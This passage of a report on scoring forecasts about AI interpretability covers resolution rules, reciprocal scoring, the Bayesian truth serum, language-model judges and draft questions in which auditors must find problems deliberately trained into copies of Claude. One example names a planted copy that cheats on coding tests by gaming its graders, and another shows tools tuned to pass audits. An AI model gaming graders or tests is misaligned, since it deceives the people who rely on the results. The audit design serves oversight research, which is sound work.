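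A majority vote also hides disagreement. Suppose 7 of 10 judges say researchers understand the model's arithmetic. The organizer can resolve the question as 1, meaning yes, or as 0.7, the share of judges who said yes. This choice can reverse the ranking of two forecasters.

| Forecast | Brier score if the majority decides | Brier score if the question resolves at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0 |
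| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |

If the result is the fraction of judges who vote yes, one judge's change of mind can move it by only 0.1, whereas it can reverse a close majority vote. But a fraction also changes what the forecast means, because forecasters now do best by stating the share of yes votes they expect. Someone who says 50% may expect an even split, or a unanimous panel without knowing which way it will go. A result of 0.7 also doesn't mean that researchers understand 70% of the model's arithmetic. Organizers should therefore choose the rule in advance, and publish the split and the reasons whichever rule they use.

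Panels can be lenient if their criteria are loose, as when the Japanese judges gave partial credit for clarifying the link between thought and neurons. The criteria for the arithmetic forecast could specify which operations and how many digits count, and whether the explanation must cover the model's mistakes. Judges would still have to decide how much detail is enough.

Judges would also need a lot of time. Metaculus makes exceptions to its 15-minute limit only for questions it considers important enough. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that scoring rules like Brier's still reward honesty when there is only a chance that someone will check the answer. To save time, an organizer could therefore collect forecasts on 50 questions and have a panel judge five of them, chosen at random. Forecasters would have a reason to take all 50 seriously, although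 five results are weak evidence of anyone's skill.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring lets organizers score forecasts without a verdict on the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two teams that don't communicate, and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median. The penalty is (*f* − *m*)², where *f* is the person's forecast and *m* is the other team's median. Organizers can calculate the penalty as soon as both teams have finished, even if the question is about the year 2100.

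A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get roughly the right answer should try to do the same. But if forecasters all expect each other to be lazy, they can score well by making the same quick guess. Friends on different teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing forecasters with strong track records and keeping the teams anonymous.

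They tested the idea on ten questions whose answers would be known within a month, such as oil prices and the number of Covid-19 cases. They recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five $100 prizes.

| Group | People | Who won the prizes | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | Those closest to the actual outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Those closest to a panel of top forecasters | −0.52 |
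| No scoring | 433 | People drawn at random | −0.34 |

Lower numbers are better, and 0 is the average error of the people whose forecasts were not scored. Reciprocal scoring therefore did about as well as ordinary scoring, and both did better than no scoring. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, ordinary scoring (−0.61) did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (−0.51).

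Lehmann objects that this was not quite the method Karger and colleagues had proposed. The participants were predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in an earlier tournament, and may have treated those forecasts as the closest available thing to the truth. They would have had less reason to do so with a team no better than their own.

In the summer of 2020, Karger's team tried the method with two equal teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters. Each team estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 and how 13 policies would change that number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation shows only that they agreed, and on the questions that could be checked, both teams' estimates were too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 it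 was about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann gives an example from a simpler game, in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" if the other player probably doesn't know the species. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument applies to facts anyone can look up, but it would not help a researcher whose unpublished experiment shows that the accepted explanation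 of the model's arithmetic fails on long numbers.

The two teams could also agree on 40% for the forecast about arithmetic while meaning different things by "understand". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests using the same approach to judge how insightful explanations are, by having forecasters predict how other forecasters rate them. This could help identify explanations that people find convincing, but some of those may be just-so stories.

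### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

The method relies on the tendency of people who hold an opinion to think it is more common than other people think it is. Someone who honestly believes that researchers understand the model's arithmetic will therefore usually expect "yes" to be surprisingly common, and can expect to earn more by saying so. A person who gives answer *k* scores

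$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here *x̄*ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is the share this person predicted, and *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer *k*. The logarithm before the plus sign rewards surprisingly common answers. The sum after it penalizes bad predictions and is zero for a perfect one, and α sets the size of the penalty.

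Suppose 100 researchers vote in 2032 on whether the field understands the model's arithmetic, and 40 say yes. Those 40 had each predicted that 35% would vote yes, and the other 60 had each predicted 20%. The geometric means of the predictions are 0.250 for yes and 0.736 for no. With α = 1, the scores are as follows.

| | Researchers who said yes | Researchers who said no |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer | ln(0.40/0.250) = 0.47 | ln(0.60/0.736) = −0.20 |
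| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.46 | −0.31 |

"Yes" scores higher, although most people said no, because both groups had expected fewer yes votes than there were. That doesn't make "yes" the right verdict, since the researchers may have underestimated how lenient their colleagues are about the word "understand".

The original formula also needs a large group, and interpretability is a small field. Prelec offered another formula for groups as small as three. However, the group must be large enough for honesty to be rewarded, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out that the necessary size depends on what people believed beforehand, which the organizer doesn't know. A group can also agree on dishonest answers that score at least as well as honest ones.

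Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify, and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Most experiments on the truth serum simply told people that honest answers would earn them the most. In one, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who really had to donate gave 44%. When people were asked the hypothetical question and told that honesty would earn them the most, the figure was 47%. The announcement alone, rather than the scoring formula, may have caused this improvement. In another experiment, the researchers left out the announcement and only showed people their scores as they went along, and the answers still became more accurate.

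A panel judging the model's arithmetic would probably benefit less from the serum. Interpretability researchers may want to make their own methods look good, and the serum could help counter that. But much of their disagreement is likely to be sincere, and honest votes would not settle how much explanation is enough.

### Language models as judges

An organizer could also use a language model to decide the outcome. a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies, describes a proposal to record the model and the prompt on a blockchain so that nobody can change them after people have bet. The organizer should also decide in advance what evidence to give the model, how many times to run it, and what to do if the runs disagree.

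Some of the best evidence on how such judges perform comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. The outcome stands unless someone else challenges it within a set period, which can be as short as two hours. People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If a dispute continues, holders of the digital token UMA vote on it.

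In 2025 the voters had to decide whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit, a question on which people had traded over $200 million. He had attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the voters decided that this was not a suit. Traders complained that the decision was subjective and that too few people controlled the voting. A question about whether scientists "understand" something would probably be harder to settle, because that word is far less clear than "suit".

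Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave 259 disputed Polymarket questions to five language models with web access. They ran each model three times and took its majority answer. The best three, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, agreed with the human voters' final decision on 88–90% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed on 78%, and a version of it built for web search agreed on 71%. The search version gave the same answer all three times on 86% of the questions, so a judge can be consistent without agreeing with the voters.

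These figures may overstate how well the models did. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before the vote, but the models may still have found the result online. The researchers also gave no simple baseline, such as how often "no" was the final decision. And the human vote is a questionable standard, since some traders thought the voters were wrong about the suit. Newer models, though, would probably judge the evidence better.

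In one study, an AI system wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and AI agents settled them. An expert checked 100 of the verdicts and found four mistakes. In two of these, the agents had answered yes or no when the question had no valid answer. Google's Gemini agents, which gave most of the verdicts, would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. This bias against annulling would matter for the forecast about arithmetic, because the right verdict might well be that the criteria do not settle it.

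An organizer can't rely on the four models Wen and colleagues tested to catch vague wording beforehand either. The models had to predict from a question's rules whether people would later dispute it. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Fixing the judge in advance is also a problem for distant forecasts, because a model chosen in 2026 might not be able to follow the latest research in 2032, and its developer might have withdrawn it by then. The organizer could choose a model with downloadable weights, or let people appeal to a human panel. The judge should also not come from the company whose model researchers claim to understand.

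### Nearer-term questions

Forecasters can also look for questions that will be settled sooner and whose answers would change their forecast on the distant one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way for experts to produce such questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is the resulting series, drawn from a study with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The distant question is whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. Forecasters also answer the four nearer-term questions that proved most informative in the study, and say how each answer would change their forecast for 2100.

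A simple measure of how informative a question is uses three probabilities. If *q* is the chance that the nearer-term answer is yes, and *a* and *b* are the chances of the distant event after a yes and after a no, then learning the answer should improve the expected Brier score on the distant forecast by

$$q(1-q)(a-b)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a panel will say in 2032 that researchers understand the model's arithmetic. The table compares two events that might happen by the end of 2028.

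| Nearer-term event | Chance it happens | Chance of a yes in 2032 if it does | Chance of a yes in 2032 if it doesn't | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers correctly predict most of the model's mistakes on new sums | 40% | 54% | 14% | 0.038 |
| Someone publishes a circuit for addition | 95% | 31% | 11% | 0.002 |

The question about mistakes is about 20 times as informative. The published circuit would tell the forecaster very little, because they already expect it.

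This method produces scores within a few years and keeps attention on things people can observe. But nobody can check *a* and *b* in 2028. A forecaster might predict the nearer-term events very well and still be wrong about what they imply for 2032. Someone still has to judge the distant question at its deadline for it to be scored.

### Explaining to an examiner

In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems in mathematics and computer science, and computers checked some of the proofs line by line. A forecast that someone will prove a particular theorem can now be very easy to settle, but it is much harder to settle whether mathematicians understand why the theorem is true, because a correct proof can exist before anyone can explain it.

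AI tools now let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, according to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. The organizers worry that such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers, so for the 2027 conference they require a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work, including the main ideas behind the proofs.

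STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides and organize the talk, but a listed author has to present it and be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch, but those who do may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits.

The rule should catch people who know almost nothing about their own paper. It is a weaker test of understanding, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask an unexpected question. A nervous author who understands the proof might also do worse than a fluent one who doesn't. The videos are private, so outsiders will not be able to check how the reviewers judged them.

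Examining people also takes a lot of time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If every submission had a video, watching them all once would take 555 to 833 hours. STOC will tell authors on 1 February whether their papers have been accepted, so it is too early to know how well the rule works.

A live examination would be a better test, because the examiner could ask why-questions and what-if questions that the researcher had not prepared for. If the subject is how a model does arithmetic, the examiner can get the right answers to the what-if questions by running the model, which is rarely possible at the edge of a science. The researcher might have to say which of 50 new sums the model will get wrong, or what it will answer when the examiner disables one of its parts. Someone who had only memorized an explanation would probably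 do badly, but someone who had studied thousands of the model's past answers might do well on the sums without knowing how it works. The examiner should therefore put the same questions to people who have seen only those answers, for comparison.

The examiner would still have to judge the answers to the why-questions, though that could change if researchers find a precise definition of a good explanation. In an August talk, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed one way to formalize the idea and conjectured that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. *Explaining computational phenomena* (Christiano, 2026) describes the work on actual explanations as preliminary and limited to simple systems, so a forecast about a large model's arithmetic still needs a human examiner.

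## Writing interpretability questions that can be scored

Judges have less to argue about when a forecast covers only things people can count. Anthropic's target that interpretability will "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 doesn't meet this standard, but a question writer can replace it with narrower questions that each cover part of what the company seems to have meant.

Even the word "detect" needs a definition. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could come months apart. Likewise, "detect" could mean that an auditor notices a model behaving oddly, says what it does wrong, or finds the cause inside the network.

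### How careful questions go wrong

Parallel's *Best practices for question writing* describes several traps. One is spurious resolution, where an event fits the question's wording but is unrelated to its purpose. For example, a question about whether a government will nationalize an AI lab could resolve as yes if the US took over Ford, because Ford does research on self-driving cars. A badly chosen threshold can also make a question uninformative. The date when AI can do 100% of jobs may depend on a few odd jobs, so a threshold of 99.999% could give a very different date.

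The most important trap for interpretability is what Parallel calls a trivial pathway. The answer to a question about when AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds depended mostly on whether anyone competent would enter the yearly contest, because few researchers were entering it. The question had seemed to be about how well AI can reason about physics. A forecast that some tool will pass a difficult audit has the same weakness if nobody has agreed to run the audit.

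Real disputes reveal other weaknesses. The table uses bets from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, as described in *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Bet | What went wrong | A rule that would help here |
|---|---|---|
| How many people watched the 2025 Oscars? | A newspaper published early figures and higher ones the next day. Kalshi used the first. | Say which version of the results counts. |
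| Will Russia capture the town of Myrnohrad? | Hours before the deadline, the maps that decided the bet wrongly showed the town as captured. The institute that publishes them called the change unapproved. | Give an outsider a sealed copy of the right answers. |
| Will the US invade Venezuela? | US forces captured the president, but the rules required an attack "intended to establish control" over territory. | Avoid criteria about intentions, or name the records that show them. |
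| Will Ukraine agree to a US mineral deal? | Traders pushed a vote towards yes while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee objected with two minutes left. | Set a long period for objections. |

*Mantic Monday* points out that the two sites settle thousands of bets a month, so a few bad cases are no surprise. It also argues that nobody can write rules for every possible event. A question writer should still fix the likely problems in advance and name someone to judge the rest.

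### Four draft questions

The questions below are drafts written for this report, and no forecasting platform has posted them. In each question, "by 2027" means by the end of 2027.

All four have the same deadline and judges. Researchers must finish any test by 31 December 2027 and publish final results by 31 January 2028. Three judges then take objections for 30 days before voting. The judges must have agreed to serve before anyone made a forecast, and must not have worked for Anthropic or on the tools in the previous two years.

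The first three questions use the most capable Claude model on general sale on 1 July 2027. An outside evaluator makes 122 copies, trains a different problem into each of 61, and gives the other 61 similar but harmless training, so that signs of retraining don't reveal which copies have a problem. If Anthropic won't allow this, the judges choose the most capable model with downloadable weights instead.

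| | 1. Audit | 2. Prediction | 3. Comparison | 4. Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes requires | Auditors correctly name the problem in at least 59 of the 61 flawed copies, with one guess per copy | An AI predicts whether 1,000 edits to prompts will change the model's behaviour, and an explanation from inside the model raises its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points | Auditors who can look inside the copies find at least 10 more of the 61 problems than auditors who can't | A finding from inside a model makes Anthropic delay, retrain, restrict or withhold it |
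| Models | All 122 copies, in random order | The original model, with no planted problems | The same 122 copies | Any Claude model considered for release in 2027 |
| Access | Chat, plus reading and changing internal activity | The tools have full access, but the predictor sees only text | One team has full access and the other only chat and text completion | The judges read the unredacted record of the decision |
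| Budget | $1,000 of computing per copy | $5 per edit | $1,000 per copy for each team | No limit |
| Baseline | The same auditors guess without seeing the copies, and name at most 6 problems | The same AI sees the model's own account of its reasons | The team without internal access | No other method had already found the problem |
| False alarms allowed | 2 of the 61 clean copies | 100 of the 500 edits that change nothing | 6 clean copies per team | None, so another method must confirm the problem |
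| If nobody runs the test | Annul | Annul | Annul | Annul if Anthropic considers no new model, but answer no if the judges can't see the record |

In the comparison, each team ranks its accusations by confidence, and the judges ignore the team's seventh false alarm and everything ranked below it. This stops a team from winning by accusing every copy.

The auditors may also chat with the copies, so a yes on the audit question alone would not show that interpretability was responsible. In the largest test so far with planted problems, the best tool needed no access to the model's internal activity. The comparison separates the effect of interpretability from that of chat. If auditors find 52 or more of the problems through chat alone, the comparison must resolve as no, which seems right because interpretability can add little where chat already works.

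Annulling a question when nobody runs the test avoids the Angry Birds problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will run the audit, and a 15% chance that the auditors will pass if it is run. If the question resolved as no when nobody ran the audit, the forecaster would have to say 3%, which readers could mistake for a low opinion of the tools. It is better to ask two questions, one on whether anyone will run the audit and one on whether the auditors will pass, with the second annulled if there is no audit. The second forecast will probably still overstate somewhat how good the tools are, because companies are more willing to take tests they expect to pass.

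Metaculus tells its question reviewers to check that a headline is no stronger or weaker than the criteria. The audit question's headline should therefore be something like "Will auditors find 59 of 61 problems planted in copies of Claude?" Anthropic's original sentence would be a much stronger headline than the test could support.

### How many planted problems are enough

Suppose auditors find 16 of 20 planted problems. Their true success rate might be higher or lower than 80%, because they could have been lucky or unlucky with those 20. A standard formula (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

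$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p̂* = 0.8, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The whole interval is above 50%, so we can conclude that the auditors find most problems of this kind, but not that they find them reliably, if "reliably" means more than 90% of the time.

Showing a rate above 90% takes a much larger test. Auditors who find exactly 90% of problems would find 28 out of 28 with probability 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, and 29 out of 29 with probability 4.7%. A perfect score on 29 problems is therefore the smallest result that shows a rate above 90% with 95% confidence. (This is a one-sided test, because only the lower limit matters.)

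Good auditors can fail if a perfect score is required, though. The table shows how often auditors would pass if their true detection rate were 95% or 99%.

| Flawed copies | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 95% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 98% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | over 99% |

The draft uses 61 as a compromise between cost and fairness. Very good auditors would almost always pass, but auditors with a true rate of 95% would fail more than half the time, and a forecaster should allow for that.

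These figures assume that the problems are independent. If the evaluator planted 15 problems in about four copies each, auditors who missed a problem once might miss it every time, and the test would provide much weaker evidence. The draft therefore requires 61 different problems. The result also applies only to problems like the planted ones, however many copies the auditors examine.

Tests on clean copies need the same care. If auditors raise two false alarms on 61 clean copies, we can be 95% confident that their false alarm rate is below 10%. Even with a much lower rate, many of the models they flag may be clean if real problems are rare. For example, if one model in 20 has a serious problem, and auditors flag 97% of these but also 3% of clean models, about 37% of the models they flag will be clean.

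In the prediction question, chance could move the difference between the two accuracy rates by about 4 percentage points either way, so a gain of 10 points is unlikely to be luck. Chance is harder to rule out in the comparison. If one team found 20 problems that the other missed, and missed 10 that the other found, there would be a 4.9% chance of a gap at least that large in its favour even if the teams were equally good. The release question involves no sample. A single case would show that interpretability had been useful once, but not how often it fails.

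### Scoring two forecasters

Mira and Tom are invented, and so are the outcomes. Mira is sceptical about interpretability and Tom is hopeful.

| Question | Mira | Tom | Outcome | Mira's squared error | Tom's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 10% | 40% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Prediction | 35% | 60% | Yes | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Comparison | 30% | 70% | No | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Release | 50% | 80% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.04 |
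| **Brier score** | | | | **0.19** | **0.21** |

Mira scores slightly better, and both beat the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. If they had forecast only Anthropic's original sentence, each could have claimed that these same results showed they were right.

The rule for missing evidence matters more than the gap between Mira's and Tom's scores. If Anthropic had withheld its records from the judges, the release question would have resolved as no, and Tom's score would have worsened to 0.36 while Mira's stayed the same. If the rule had instead been to annul the question, Mira would have scored 0.17 and Tom 0.27.

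Four questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster, especially since two of them depend on the same 122 copies. The questions are more useful for showing where Mira and Tom disagree. They are furthest apart on whether interpretability beats simpler methods, so they should probably argue about that.

### Objections to strict questions

People who are rewarded for passing a test tend to work on passing it, as developers of sparse autoencoders have already done with their own scores. If Anthropic wanted the audit question to resolve yes, it could train its tools on thousands of planted problems. The tools might then pass the audit but still miss problems that arise naturally.

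The evaluator can make this harder by keeping its planting methods secret and changing them each year. The prediction question also helps, because it uses behaviour that nobody planted. But these measures only slow the distortion, so the first audit will probably be the most trustworthy. The judges should replace the test once someone passes it.

Other critics worry that strict criteria fail to measure what matters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* lists the trade-off between rigor and relevance first among ten challenges for forecasting tournaments. One response, from *Systematizing epistemics*, is to state a question's purpose and let it guide the judges when the wording is ambiguous. The four drafts are meant to show whether Anthropic could find a serious problem that it doesn't know about before releasing a model. Suppose the planted problem is that a copy cheats on coding tests,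 and an auditor writes that it "games its graders". The question's wording doesn't settle whether this names the problem, but the stated purpose suggests that it does, because a developer could act on that description.

Judges should use intent only to settle ambiguous cases like this one. If they could also use it to override a clear rule, forecasters would again be predicting the judges' taste.

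Companies also control access to their models and records. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR recently had unusually good access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

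Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If it does, the release question will be much easier to judge. Until then, the first three questions can still be scored by falling back to a model with downloadable weights, but a result on another company's model is only indirect evidence about Claude.

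Forecasters may also influence the outcome. In 2025 the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. The market was worth about $50,000, as *Mantic Monday* notes, and the executive is a billionaire, so money is unlikely to have been the motive. An auditor who had bet on "no" could also influence the result by searching less carefully, and nobody would notice. People who plant the problems, run the audit or judge it should therefore not bet on it. Anthropic's other employees could still publish forecasts if they name their employer.

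Metaculus warns against questions where the forecast could do harm by affecting the result, but here the effect might be good. A public forecast of 10% might embarrass Anthropic into building better tools, which would benefit everyone else even though it would worsen the forecasters' scores.

### When AI does the research

A forecaster who uses a base rate from past decades assumes that research will continue at roughly the same pace. That assumption is doubtful for AI companies in late 2026. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

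| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents complete a task that takes a person 2–4 hours, without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate |
| The same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | The same |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Claude supplies some of the ratings |

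None of these figures measures how fast research advances. METR tried to estimate this for Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

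A forecaster can use such a figure to adjust a base rate. Suppose the past record suggests a 10% chance per year of reaching some interpretability goal. If research goes *s* times as fast, one calendar year contains *s* years of work at the old pace, and the chance becomes

$$1 - 0.9^{s}$$

This gives a chance of 18% for METR's main estimate of 1.9, and between 11% and 26% for the range from 1.1 to 2.9. The adjustment is worth making, but on these figures the goal remains unlikely. A much greater speed-up would make it likely, with a 65% chance at ten times the old pace.

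Interpretability may not speed up by the same factor as the work METR measured. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, so an average can be far from the rate for a particular kind of work. AI could run many of the experiments that interpretability researchers now run. But researchers also have to decide whether an explanation is any good, and OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' research judgment. The models that interpretability tools must explain are also changing quickly.

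Recent forecasts of AI progress have been both too low and too high. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's.

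Both may be right, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. The audit question resembles a benchmark, with fixed copies and known answers, so AI could improve the results quickly. The release question depends on meetings, managers and messy evidence, so AI will probably affect it more slowly.

Conditional questions let a forecaster deal with this uncertainty openly. Suppose Mira first forecasts whether Anthropic will report that Claude led at least half of its AI research and development in June 2027, and gives this 40%. She then puts the chance of a yes on the audit question at 19% if that happens and 4% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is

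$$0.4 \times 0.19 + 0.6 \times 0.04 = 0.10$$

This matches the 10% she gave before, but now other people can see how much of it depends on automation. When the June figure appears, Mira is committed to either 19% or 4%, and can't claim afterwards that she had expected fast progress. The question should specify the method Anthropic used in August 2026, since the company could otherwise change what counts as Claude "leading" a task.

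The gap between 19% and 4% doesn't show that automation would cause better interpretability, because a company with plenty of money might have both more automation and more interpretability researchers. *Mantic Monday* describes the same problem in markets on whether the economy would do better under one party or the other, since a lucky oil discovery could affect both the election and the economy. The problem doesn't matter to Mira, who only wants an accurate forecast, but it would matter to a funder who used her numbers to decide whether to pay for more automation.

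### Targets a company can be held to

Companies could apply most of these rules to their own targets, with one change. If nobody runs the test, the target should count as missed, because the company can arrange for someone to run it.

The target's wording should be in an archive that the company can't edit. Anthropic already does part of this for its safety roadmap by keeping a dated log of changes and an archive of earlier goals. In May 2026, for example, it moved the deadline for part of a security project from 15 May to 30 September. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" that part, although it had not focused on physical security. It also renamed a related project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thought the old name suggested too narrow an approach. These decisions may all have been sensible, but outsiders can judge them only because Anthropic recorded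 them. An independent copy would preserve the record if the company stopped keeping it.

An outside grader is harder to arrange but matters more. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI had set the goal, defined the term and made the measurements itself. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of only 4–8 hours had needed at least one human intervention. The verdict may still be fair, since the definition allows for human direction, but the definition sets no required success rate or limit on human help.

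Outside graders sometimes reach different conclusions from the company they are grading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company should choose its grader and agree on what the grader may see and publish when it sets the target.

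Companies almost never attach probabilities to their targets, although doing so would make it much easier for them to be honest. Without a probability, a target could be a promise, an expectation or a hope. Suppose a company sets ten goals, says it is 90% confident of each, and meets six. Its Brier score is 0.33. If it had said 60%, the same results would have given it a better score of 0.24, and it would not have overpromised.

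A company could still score very well by setting goals it is certain to meet. To prevent this, independent forecasters should give their own probabilities on the day the company announces its goals. If they think a goal is 97% likely to be met, people learn very little about the company when it meets that goal, and they can see this before the company claims a success.
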